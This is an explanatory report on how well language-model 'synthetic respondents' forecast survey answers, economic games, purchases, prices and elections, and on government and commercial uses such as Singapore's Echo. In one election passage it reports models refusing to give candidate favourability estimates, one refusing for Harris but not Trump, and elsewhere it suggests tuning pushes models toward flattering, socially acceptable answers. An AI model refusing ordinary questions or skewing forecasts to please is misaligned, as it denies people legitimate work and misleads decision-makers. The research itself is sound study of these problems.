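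The twins distorted people's answers in five ways. Their answers varied less than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied on stereotypes, since their answers were closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They leaned towards certain views, and they were too rational and well informed.

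The twins' leanings are the result most relevant to over-optimistic forecasts. The twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes to improve everyone's health care, more favourable to regulating companies' fees and surcharges, more trusting of other people, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A government planning such policies would have received too favourable a forecast. DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the twins, also reports that richer descriptions of a person can make the simulated answers more progressive, so adding detail does not reliably remove bias.

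Simulating people as too rational can make a forecast too pessimistic. Many policies rely on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. For example, a city might enrol every driver in automatic payment unless they opt out. The twins did not reproduce this effect in a new experiment, so they would have understated how well automatic enrolment works. They did show a strong default effect in a classic, widely described experiment, probably because the model had learned the result from its training text. Testing a model on famous experiments can therefore make its forecasts of treatment effects look more accurate than they are.

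Peng and colleagues looked for these distortions after seeing the overall results, so the list is exploratory even though the studies were preregistered. The distortions may also depend on the information used to build each twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applied the same five benchmarks to simulations built from people's detailed accounts of themselves. The simulations' answers agreed more with those of the real participants than with those of the underlying model, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found for their twins.

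### Whether tuning or model size is to blame

None of these results shows that preference tuning causes models to overstate effects. Li and Ji compared three finished assistants but no base models. Peng and colleagues name training on human feedback as one possible source of the twins' leanings, along with the original training text and the developers' standing instructions.

A leaflet might have a larger effect in a simulation than in a trial for several reasons other than preference tuning. A model processes every word of a leaflet that a resident might skim or throw away. The text also appears just before the question, which may suggest that it should affect the answer. Published research reports many successful interventions, so a base model trained on that research could predict success without any tuning. Tuning could add to each of these effects by making a model more responsive to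 the contents of its prompt.

Stronger models forecast some results better. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts. Li and Ji used three lightweight models and acknowledge that larger or newer ones might behave differently. They used the same three models for two further trials, so those results do not show whether stronger models would.

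Other evidence suggests that size alone does not stop models from overstating effects. GPT-4 was much larger than the models in Li and Ji's tests, but it still overstated effects in the American survey experiments. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and no set-up performed more than modestly well. Those repeats measured how well twins matched people, not specifically how well they predicted treatment effects. It is therefore uncertain how much the strongest models of late 2026 overstate effects.

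### Ranking messages without trusting the sizes

There is better evidence that models can help choose between messages than that they can estimate the size of each message's effect. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to generate ideas and screen candidates until someone has checked the effects against real experiments. An agency with twenty draft leaflets could use a model to pick the four most promising and then test those on residents. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly proposes that researchers use model predictions to supplement real participants' answers, not replace them.

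Screening works only if the model overstates the effects of all the messages in a similar way. GPT's overstatement on climate policy varied by 2.4 points between types of intervention, which is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a factual leaflet truly adds 2 points and an emotional letter adds 1. If the model overstates the leaflet's effect by 3.8 points and the letter's by 6.2, it will forecast 5.8 points for the leaflet and 7.2 for the letter, and the agency will drop the better message. Comparing messages of the same type is safer, because they are more likely to share an error.

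## Comparisons with behaviour, purchases and prices

A transport agency also has to predict how many drivers will pay its road charge, how many will evade it, and how many bus passes it can sell at a given price. Language models do not always err in the sponsor's favour on such questions. GPT-4 overestimated how much money people give away, but in a repeated game of cooperation, the model closest to human behaviour mostly cooperated less than people did. Studies of shoppers have produced conflicting results, and none of those described here compares a synthetic forecast with real sales.

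### Giving money to a stranger

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. The second player cannot reward or punish the first, so the gift measures generosity rather than strategy. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 versions of the game that researchers had run with people in 12 countries. They gave each set to GPT-4 and asked how 1,000 people in the country where that version was run would choose.

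In the 94 experiments with standard rules, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. Its forecast was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments, the researchers could also compare the most common choices.

| Choice | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

Capraro and colleagues suggest that optimistic training text or training on human feedback may have made GPT-4's predictions about people too favourable, but they did not test a base model. GPT-4 may also have spread its forecast too evenly over the options, which could explain the error because a perfectly even spread from nothing to everything has an average gift of 50%. If its predictions were biased towards fairness, they should have included too many equal splits, but they included too few.

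A version of the game with only two options gives a little more evidence that GPT-4's forecasts are really optimistic about how people behave. Players could steal the other player's money or leave it. GPT-4 predicted that 55% would leave it, but 29% did. Spreading the forecast too evenly across the two options could have raised the prediction to 50% at most.

### Cooperating with neighbours

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared models with people in a repeated game of cooperation. In each round, every player chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all of the player's neighbours in a network. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 units by cooperating or 10 by defecting. A player earned nothing from a neighbour who defected.

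The researchers tried nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 players. Cooperation varied widely between models, so they continued with the one that best matched the human data, a version of Meta's Llama 4. They then tested it on a second network, where some players had 2 neighbours and others had up to 16, and repeated both tests with the neighbours reshuffled every round.

| Network | Cooperation, people | Cooperation, Llama 4 | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, Llama 4 |
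|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Llama 4 reproduced the general course of the human game, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Its average level of cooperation was too low in three of the four conditions, so a sponsor hoping for cooperation would have received an overly pessimistic forecast. The rough match in totals is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose Llama 4 for its fit to the same human experiment.

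Individual behaviour matched less well. Simulated players differed from one another less than people did, and they followed different rules when deciding whether to cooperate. On the grid, after a round in which a player had cooperated, the simulated probability of cooperating again differed from the human probability by an average of 39 percentage points. After a round of defection, simulated players responded to their neighbours' choices in the opposite direction to people. Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought fluctuations in cooperation on the fixed networks closer to the human pattern but did not correct their decision rules.

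An agency could therefore use such a simulation to correctly predict the share of drivers who pay and still misjudge what happens once evasion becomes visible. In paired tests, tuned models were also weak at predicting the later rounds of repeated games.

Switching models can change the forecast. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 simulated residents chose between nine neighbourhoods. Each resident was happiest in a half-full neighbourhood, but moves that suited one resident could leave the whole city worse off. Residents simulated with OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini put their own comfort first, although a public message board made them more altruistic. Those simulated with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 put the city first, even when this left them worse off. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show which group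 behaves more like real people.

*PAVE* (2026) describes a similar split over enforcement. Simulated players could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. GPT-4o's players joined the first and cooperated, while players run by reasoning models joined the second and exploited it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are also reasoning models, so training for reasoning does not always make simulated people selfish.

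### Expecting people to work out the odds

Models can also be wrong about how carefully people decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles. The standard rational rule is to take the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff over many tries. For example, a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10 have the same expected value.

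Across 9,831 problems, people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what people would do, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o followed the rule much less closely, but its correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to those of humans.

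Step-by-step reasoning had improved Verasight's political forecasts. The difference may be that a model reasoning about a voter uses the voter's party and background, while a model reasoning about a gamble correctly does a calculation that many people never do.

Assuming that people calculate carefully can make a forecast too rosy or too gloomy, depending on the expected cost of each option. Suppose a driver can pay a $9 road charge or risk a $100 fine. If cameras catch 5% of evaders, evasion costs $5 on average, so a model that assumes careful calculation will predict widespread evasion. That forecast would be too gloomy, because many real drivers would pay out of habit or honesty. If cameras catch 20%, evasion costs $20 on average, and the model will predict that nearly everyone pays. That forecast would be too rosy, because real drivers forget to pay or assume that they won't be caught.

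An official reading the simulated drivers' reasons may struggle to notice the error, because people also expect others to be rational. In a second test, GPT-4o inferred what someone wanted from what that person had chosen, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people made.

Liu and colleagues tested only tuned models, all from 2024 or earlier. In the paired tests, tuned models predicted choices between lotteries better than their base versions did, so preference tuning is not obviously to blame.

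### Obeying rules

Few studies test compliance directly, and none of the studies described here compares a forecast with the share of people who pay a tax or sort their recycling. Health measures have received more attention. *From Risk Perception to Behavior* (2026) simulates mask wearing, hand washing and disinfection, and *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) cites two further studies, one on compliance with pandemic measures and one on vaccination choices.

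In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) simulated a 15-day quarantine game that students in Baghdad had played on their phones. Each day, a player could stay in quarantine for 5 points or go out for 10 or 15 points and risk infection. Players who died in the game lost everything. The researchers gave the simulated players the real students' survey answers about health risks.

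In the runs that assigned players to China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom, quarantine rates started at about 5%, peaked at 58–65% on the sixth day and then declined. The country label made no significant difference. A government that adds only its country's name to a prompt may therefore get much the same forecast as any other government.

The study compares the students' and simulated players' reasons for quarantining but not their quarantine rates, so it cannot show whether the models overestimated obedience. Health beliefs explained little of the behaviour in either group, though simulated players who thought the disease was severe quarantined more. Strong health beliefs also changed how much cost mattered to the students, an effect the simulation did not reproduce. Ferencz and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may favour the responsible choice, or that the models may have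 inferred that the aim was to stop infections.

Taking everyday precautions against fraud and snooping is another behaviour similar to compliance. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated versions of published experiments. Eleven tests measured whether a change in the situation altered behaviour, such as whether a visible link to a privacy policy made people give real details about themselves. A score of 50 out of 100 meant the change had no effect, and higher scores meant an effect in the right direction.

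The median score was 51.5, which under the scoring formula means the behaviour was only about 15% more common in the condition that should have encouraged it. The formula does not compare the size of an effect with the human result, so even a high score would not show that a model had forecast the size correctly. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

A persona's description can create an ideal citizen. In one questionnaire item, the researchers asked simulated people how often they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the descriptions covered only general attitudes to privacy, 461 of 759 gave the top answer on a five-point scale, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When a model wrote descriptions tailored to the questionnaire's subject, 754 gave the top answer and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. An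 agency that describes its simulated residents as people who care about recycling should expect a similar result.

A forecast that matches a survey perfectly can still overstate compliance. *Determinants of personal protective measures use to prevent the spread*, a Canadian study of precautions against respiratory infections, cites evidence that up to 99% of people report following such measures, while observers have recorded rates as low as 46% in healthcare settings. These figures are extremes from different studies, but a model that reproduced the self-reports would also reproduce any exaggeration in them.

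### Soft drinks, coffee and personal-care products

Two of the three consumer studies here found synthetic shoppers too enthusiastic. In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins*, a study from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 461 Americans who regularly bought soft drinks and had GPT-4o answer as each of them, using only demographic details. The synthetic shoppers correctly preferred famous brands such as Coca-Cola to lesser-known ones such as Moxie, but they chose the famous brands too often and rated both kinds too highly. Their ratings differed from the real ones by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

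Verasight's coffee study, *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025), found larger errors, averaging 19.8 percentage points. It compared the answers of 1,519 US adults with those GPT-5 gave when answering as the same people.

| Answer | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |
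| Have heard of Dunkin' | 87% | 100% |

Variance compression could explain the first two rows, because daily coffee is the most likely habit for most personas and the model gives that answer too often. It explains the Dunkin' purchases less well, since slightly more than half of real people had not bought any. The model may have overestimated those purchases because the brand is well known.

In the study, GPT-5 also erred in the opposite direction. It underestimated the Net Promoter Score for all four brands tested, by 18 points on average, even though its prompts for this question included each person's coffee habits. The score is the share of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a brand at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the share who rate it at 6 or below.

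Synthetic respondents also matched real people poorly on new products. Real people divided their first choices fairly evenly among several invented autumn drinks, but 66% of synthetic respondents picked the same one. Adding coffee habits to the prompts cut the average error on this question from 18 points to 11.

The third study, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), found that synthetic answers were less positive than human ones. It used 57 surveys of new personal-care products, with 9,300 American participants in all. Several of the researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive or for PyMC Labs, a consultancy. Human purchase intent averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale and barely differed between products. Synthetic shoppers used more of the scale and gave weaker products lower ratings than people did.

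### Turning free text into a rating

When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 5, it usually answered 3, the middle of the scale, so they let it answer in its own words and converted the text afterwards. They used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar each answer was to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. They then subtracted the lowest similarity from all five and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

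Suppose a synthetic shopper writes, "I'd probably try it, if it isn't too expensive." Its similarities to the statements for ratings 1 to 5 might be 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting 0.40 from each leaves 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.18. Dividing these by their total gives 0%, 9%, 22%, 36% and 33%, for an average rating of 3.9.

This raised the similarity between GPT-4o's answers and the human ones from 0.26 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. But part of the new variety comes from the conversion, which spreads a single answer over several ratings even if every synthetic shopper writes the same sentence. The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on others.

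Another experiment shows that a model can match the average human response but still be poor at telling good products from bad ones. With no demographic details in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human average of 4.0 by rating nearly every product highly, and its distributions were even closer to the human ones than when it had those details. However, its ability to distinguish between products fell from 92% of the best achievable correlation to 50%.

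### Whether the way of asking explains the conflict

Maier and colleagues argue that models' answers are too positive and too narrow because of how researchers ask, not because of the models. If so, the free-text method should have removed the excess positivity from the soft-drink ratings. When Kaiser and colleagues tried it, the ratings became more varied but stayed too high.

The direct ratings are stronger evidence against this explanation. Both studies asked GPT-4o for a number, and its answers were too low for personal-care products and too high for soft drinks, so the way of asking cannot fully explain the difference.

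In their versions of the free-text method, Kaiser and colleagues let the model write the reference statements and kept only the best-matching rating, while Maier and colleagues averaged over six hand-tuned sets of statements and kept the full spread of ratings. A more careful version might have helped with soft drinks, but the products and the human benchmarks probably matter too. A model's training data contains a great deal of praise for Coca-Cola and nothing about an unreleased toothpaste. A synthetic sample also has little room to be more positive than real shoppers when they already average 4.0 out of 5.

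None of these studies included a base model, so the role of preference tuning remains unknown.

### From intentions to sales

People tend to say they will buy more than they do. They answer politely, forget their budgets and never see the product on a shelf beside its rivals. A synthetic sample that matches a survey of intentions will therefore usually overstate sales. The full error has two parts:

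forecast − sales = (forecast − survey) + (survey − sales)

Suppose 40% of residents say in a survey that they would buy a new bus pass, a synthetic sample gives a figure of 35%, and 15% buy one. The synthetic figure is 5 points below the survey figure but 20 points above the share who bought a pass. The lower ratings in the Colgate-Palmolive study could likewise be closer to what shoppers would do, but the researchers compared them only with other stated intentions.

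### Changing only the price

A firm setting a price or a government setting a tax needs a demand curve, which shows how many people buy at each price when nothing else changes. A simple way to estimate one with a language model is to send the same prompt several times, changing only the price. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) found that changing the price in the prompt also changes other conditions in the simulation.

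Researchers tested 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from free to twice the usual price. Raising the price in the prompt also raised GPT-4o mini's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time, what the competing product cost, and how long the item would stay fresh. These estimates are sensible for real shops, where a high price often means that prices are high everywhere. But they ruin the experiment, because the simulated shoppers at $4 and $6 differ in more than the price they face.

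Suppose a city sells 400 monthly bus passes at $50 and would sell 280 at $70. The model correctly predicts 400 sales at $50. But when the prompt gives a price of $70, it predicts sales as if train fares had risen too, and its forecast of 360 is 80 too high.

| Price of pass | Real buyers | Forecast buyers | Real revenue | Forecast revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 400 | 400 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
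| $70 | 280 | 360 | $19,600 | $25,200 |

The higher price actually reduces the number of buyers by 120, but the model forecasts a drop of only 40. The city would raise the price expecting to take in $5,200 more, but would take in $400 less.

In the supermarket test, demand among 1,000 real survey participants fell steadily as prices rose. The demand GPT-4o mini predicted rose at first and then fell, even when the result for free products was excluded. The model treated cheap items as close to their expiry date, which could help explain why it predicted that people would avoid bargains.

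Adding facts to the prompt only partly solves the problem. Demographic details improved the simulated demand curve. But when the researchers fixed the price of the product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its rival and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't compare the prices. In another test, adding personal traits one at a time first reduced the error and then increased it.

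Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price is drawn at random and from what range. Otherwise the prompt could mean "what happens if the shop sets the price at $6?" or "what happens in shops where the price is $6?", and one number cannot correctly answer both. For GPT-4o mini, the new prompt cut the average error in the predicted share of buyers from 53 to 40 percentage points. Other OpenAI models also improved, by 1% to more than 60%.

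The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from that change, since models often predict a group better than they imitate its members. Training GPT-4o mini on real answers about other kinds of product helped far more, cutting the error to 13 points with the old prompt and to 11 when both training and testing used the new one.

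This problem does not depend on preference tuning, because a base model would be given the same ambiguous question. It also does not always favour the sponsor. A model that underestimates how many buyers a higher price drives away is too optimistic for a firm planning a price rise, but too pessimistic for a government that wants a sugar tax to reduce consumption. The real demand curve in these tests also came from stated intentions, not sales.

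## Election forecasts fixed before the vote

Election results measure what people did, rather than what they told a survey or said they intended to do. If the analyst finalizes the forecast before anyone votes, the model cannot have learned the result in training.

### Memory of past results

Language models train on news reports and encyclopedia articles, which record who won earlier elections. Verasight describes a 2024 study in which Yu and colleagues had a chatbot fill in survey answers for the 2020 presidential race. The simulated state results correlated with the real ones at above 0.9 and gave the right winner. The chatbot may have inferred the votes from people's traits or reproduced the result from its training data, and a test run four years after the election cannot show which.

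*LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) found that models' swing-state predictions generally favoured Democrats, but for 2016 they favoured Donald Trump. Memory probably explains this exception too, because his victory that year was in the training data.

If a forecast is fixed before the vote, the model cannot have memorized the result, and the analyst cannot adjust the prompt until the answer matches it. Argyle and colleagues' test on the 2020 election ruled out only memorization, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 but the researchers already knew who had won.

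A forecast fixed before the vote can still depend on polls. In October 2026, the newsletter writer David Wheeler asked ten chatbots who would win the US Senate (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler, 2026). After reading polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model, all ten chose the Democrats. Without the polls, six said the Republicans would keep control. The Democrats won a majority of 56 seats to 44. One informal trial proves little, but an agency asking a chatbot how the public will react to a new road charge would also have no polls to give it.

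### Why elections are an easy case

Most people vote for the same party as last time. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) cites a large survey of 2026 midterm voters. In that survey, 97% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris for president in 2024 backed Democrats for the House of Representatives, and 91% of those who had voted for Trump backed Republicans. A forecaster who knew only each person's 2024 vote could therefore have predicted about 94% of these choices.

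The remaining voters can still decide the result. People who had not voted in 2024 favoured Democrats by 71% to 25%, a margin of 46 points. If they made up a tenth of the electorate and a model split them evenly, that mistake alone would shift the forecast margin 4.6 points towards the Republicans.

### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

Verasight applied its synthetic method to 14 competitive Senate elections. It began with a table of 21 million combinations of personal traits, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It then drew 1,000 personas for each state and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with early returns.

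| | Synthetic sample | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average of the squared errors, so large misses count for more than they do in a plain average. Errors of 2, 4 and 12 points have a plain average of 6 but a root-mean-square error of 7.4.

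The measure combines a consistent tilt with scatter around it. The synthetic sample's error of 8.3 points includes a tilt of 5.7 points, which leaves 6.0 points of scatter (√(8.3² − 5.7²)). The same calculation gives 5.1 points for the polls. If forecasters had known each method's tilt and removed it, the gap in error between the two methods would have shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.9.

However, nobody could have known the direction of the polling error in advance. According to Morris, 2026 was the first time since 2012 that polls underestimated the Democrats overall, so a pollster who corrected for the usual error would have made the forecast worse.

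The comparison is also less decisive than it might seem from 14 races. A national swing moves all the states together, so their errors are not independent, and the number of winners called differed by only one.

The synthetic sample erred towards Republicans by 5.7 points, and polling averages shared 3.8 points of that error. Voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks could explain some of the shared error, but later polls also erred in the same direction. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

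Accuracy varied greatly between pollsters. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared final polls in six close Senate races. The average absolute error ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrats. Those polls came later than Verasight's forecasts and covered fewer races, so the errors are not directly comparable. They still suggest that a good late poll would serve a client who can wait better than either method in the table.

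Turnout may explain part of the tilt. Morris blames most of the polling miss on pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. In his own surveys with Verasight, the full sample of adults matched Trump's narrow win in 2024, but those who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris by 5.2 points. A synthetic sample built to match 2024 could therefore have too many Republicans unless the model correctly predicts who won't vote. This error would look like partisan bias in GPT-6 Sol even if the model had none.

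### Voters without a firm party

Verasight also compared its synthetic voters with a survey of actual voters that it had contributed data to. The synthetic sample usually got the direction of differences between groups right, and the correlation between the two sets of group results was 0.79. But the differences were too small, whereas Smith found that differences between groups were too large among Pew's digital twins.

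The largest errors were among young people, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Past party loyalty is little help in predicting how these people will vote. A model that keeps them near the middle will overestimate Republican support in a year when they move strongly towards the Democrats, and would overestimate Democratic support in a strong Republican year.

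### The House vote in the same election

A second forecast of the 2026 midterms erred towards the Democrats. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House elections in *Polling Without People*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association. They gave personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news. The personas then answered questions in stages about turnout and candidate choice, and a statistical model turned their answers into national and district estimates.

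The synthetic forecast put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. With more than 116 million votes counted, their lead was 13.5 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). The forecast therefore overstated their lead by about 5 points, and the polling average understated it by about the same amount.

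Jonaitis and colleagues compared their estimate with polls and described a persistent leftward bias. When measured against the votes, that bias is about half as large. Polling error can be mistaken for error in the estimate in any comparison that treats polls as the truth, including most of the survey tests of synthetic respondents.

Personas with only demographic details gave the Democrats a smaller lead than fuller personas did. The researchers also showed news to a random selection of personas, which favoured the Democrats by more than the others did, though the estimates were very uncertain. An analyst can thus move the forecast towards one party by adding material to the prompt, without changing the model.

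### Harris and Trump in 2024

Other models greatly overstated Kamala Harris's popularity in 2024. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), a project that questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The prompts used no personas and asked each model to predict the percentage of voters who would tell an exit poll they had a favourable opinion of a candidate.

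All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favourability on average. The median forecast was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo forecast well above 80%, although the polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. Internet access did not reliably reduce the error.

The errors for Trump were smaller. The models underestimated his ratings compared with polls by Gallup and Quinnipiac, but overestimated them compared with three others. A simple bias towards Democrats should have made the models underrate Trump as consistently as they overrated Harris.

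Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had far more text about Trump, who had dominated the news for a decade, than about Harris as a presidential candidate. They also suggest that safety training may push models towards answers that seem less risky or more socially acceptable. Some models refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. Post-training probably caused these refusals, but they do not show that it also raised Harris's ratings in the models that answered.

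The benchmark was imperfect because the prompts were about voters, while three of the five polls covered all adults. That difference is far too small to explain a forecast above 80%.

### Turnout in Europe

The largest error in these election forecasts was in turnout. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *United in Diversity?*, built 26,047 personas from a 2023 survey across the European Union and had GPT-4 Turbo predict each person's vote in the 2024 European Parliament elections. The model predicted average turnout of 83%, but actual turnout was 49%. It predicted the winning party correctly in 11 of the 27 countries, and its party vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 points.

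LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) confirms that the researchers made these predictions before the vote. In Germany, the model also underestimated support for the far right.

Idealization would produce both errors, because voting is a civic duty and many people disapprove of extremist parties. An official hoping for high turnout would have received a very optimistic forecast. But the personas came from survey respondents, who are probably more likely to vote than people who refuse surveys. The prompt also asked for a single answer, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting could become a certain voter. Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout even more, so the fault is probably not specific to GPT-4 Turbo.

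### What opposite errors imply

| Forecast | Method | Benchmark | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's ratings, 2024 | Direct question to nine model set-ups | Polls | Too favourable to Harris |
| Trump's ratings, 2024 | Direct question | Polls | Mixed |
| German vote for the European Parliament, 2024 | Personas, GPT-4 Turbo | Votes | Too low for the far right |
| US House, 2026 | Personas with life stories, some with news | Votes | Too Democratic |
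| US Senate, 2026 | Personas, GPT-6 Sol | Votes | Too Republican |

These results rule out a constant tilt towards one party across all models and methods. The tilt changed direction even within Verasight's work. Its first experiment, in 2025, overstated disapproval of Trump, as FlowingData notes, but its Senate forecasts were too favourable to his party.

The forecasts do not show that the errors are random. They differ in model, question, prompt and year, and each set-up could have its own consistent bias. Testing for such bias would require using the same model and method across several elections, including some that the Democrats lose. Developers replace their models so often that few set-ups will last long enough.

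A partisan tilt in a forecast is also different from optimism. The Senate forecast would have pleased a Republican campaign and worried a Democratic one, and the House forecast would have done the reverse. Sycophancy is a poor explanation for Harris's high ratings, because the favourability question included no preference for either candidate.

New information about real people may help more than a better persona. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes an AI poll that drew its 2024 sample from real social-media users. The poll still underestimated Republicans, but by less than leading pollsters did. Its overall error was about the same as the average pollster's.

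### From candidates to unfamiliar rules

Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for synthetic samples, but real polls did better. Residents facing a new road charge have no earlier vote to repeat and, unlike voters in a Senate race, don't have to take a side.

A correct election forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast reaction to the charge. An incorrect one is more informative, because a model that misjudges independents and occasional voters is likely to struggle when most residents are in a similar position.

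Along with the Senate forecasts, Verasight set up a harder test by generating answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were not yet public. Once the results are published, researchers will be able to compare the method's errors on those questions with its errors on the vote in the same year.

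## How governments, campaigns and firms use these forecasts

Governments, campaigns and firms that use synthetic respondents rarely publish their forecasts or their errors. Verasight published its election forecasts and then its errors, but outsiders still know much less about how such forecasts are used than about how they perform in tests. The best-documented government tool, in Singapore, is used to find objections, not to estimate support. Most other accounts come from companies that sell forecasts or from journalists reporting what they were told.

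### Singapore's Echo

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built an app called Echo that tries out government announcements on simulated citizens. According to GovTech's official account, *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026), an officer pastes in a draft, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporean respond as those people might. The app also checks pictures. GovTech gives the example of a British poster that misfired in January 2021. It urged people to stay at home during the pandemic and showed women teaching, cleaning and minding children while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days.

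GovTech based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups as well as lists of traits, so the personas' answers should trace back to opinions Singaporeans have expressed.

The team tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement of $2 billion over three years for the Progressive Wage Credit Scheme, which helps employers fund raises for workers earning up to $3,000 a month. A persona of a small or medium-sized business owner objected to the cost, regulatory burden and manpower demands. Another, described as a critical intellectual, asked what would change structurally once the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording about what employers get, and when, might answer the objection about cost. The intellectual's question is about the policy itself, so an officer may have to refer it to a superior or put it to a real focus group.

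The owner's objections reflected concerns that employers had raised in earlier focus groups. Echo can therefore bring a known complaint to an officer who never saw the transcripts, which is useful because findings often stay with the team that commissioned them. The test is weaker evidence that Echo can anticipate a new complaint.

GovTech Singapore tells officers to treat the output of simulated personas as hypotheses, not conclusions, and warns that the personas do not represent public opinion. The aim is to improve focus groups, not to hold fewer of them. Treating the output this way limits the harm from an overly optimistic forecast, because even an officer who misses an objection has no support figure, such as 58%, to show a minister. Officers could still be falsely reassured if they take mild simulated objections as a sign that the public will react mildly.

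### Electric Twin and the British government

Electric Twin, a London company, offers policymakers predictions of how a population would answer a question. Its founders are Ben Warner, who advised Boris Johnson on data, and Alex Cooper, who set up Britain's mass testing for COVID-19. BusinessCloud reports that they have raised £10 million. (The company also has a product called Echo, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Electric Twin*, which is separate from Singapore's.)

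Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, an interview with Warner, describes the company's models as 96% accurate and 100,000 times as fast as traditional surveys. The article does not explain what the 96% measures, and some accuracy scores stay high even when a forecast misidentifies the majority opinion.

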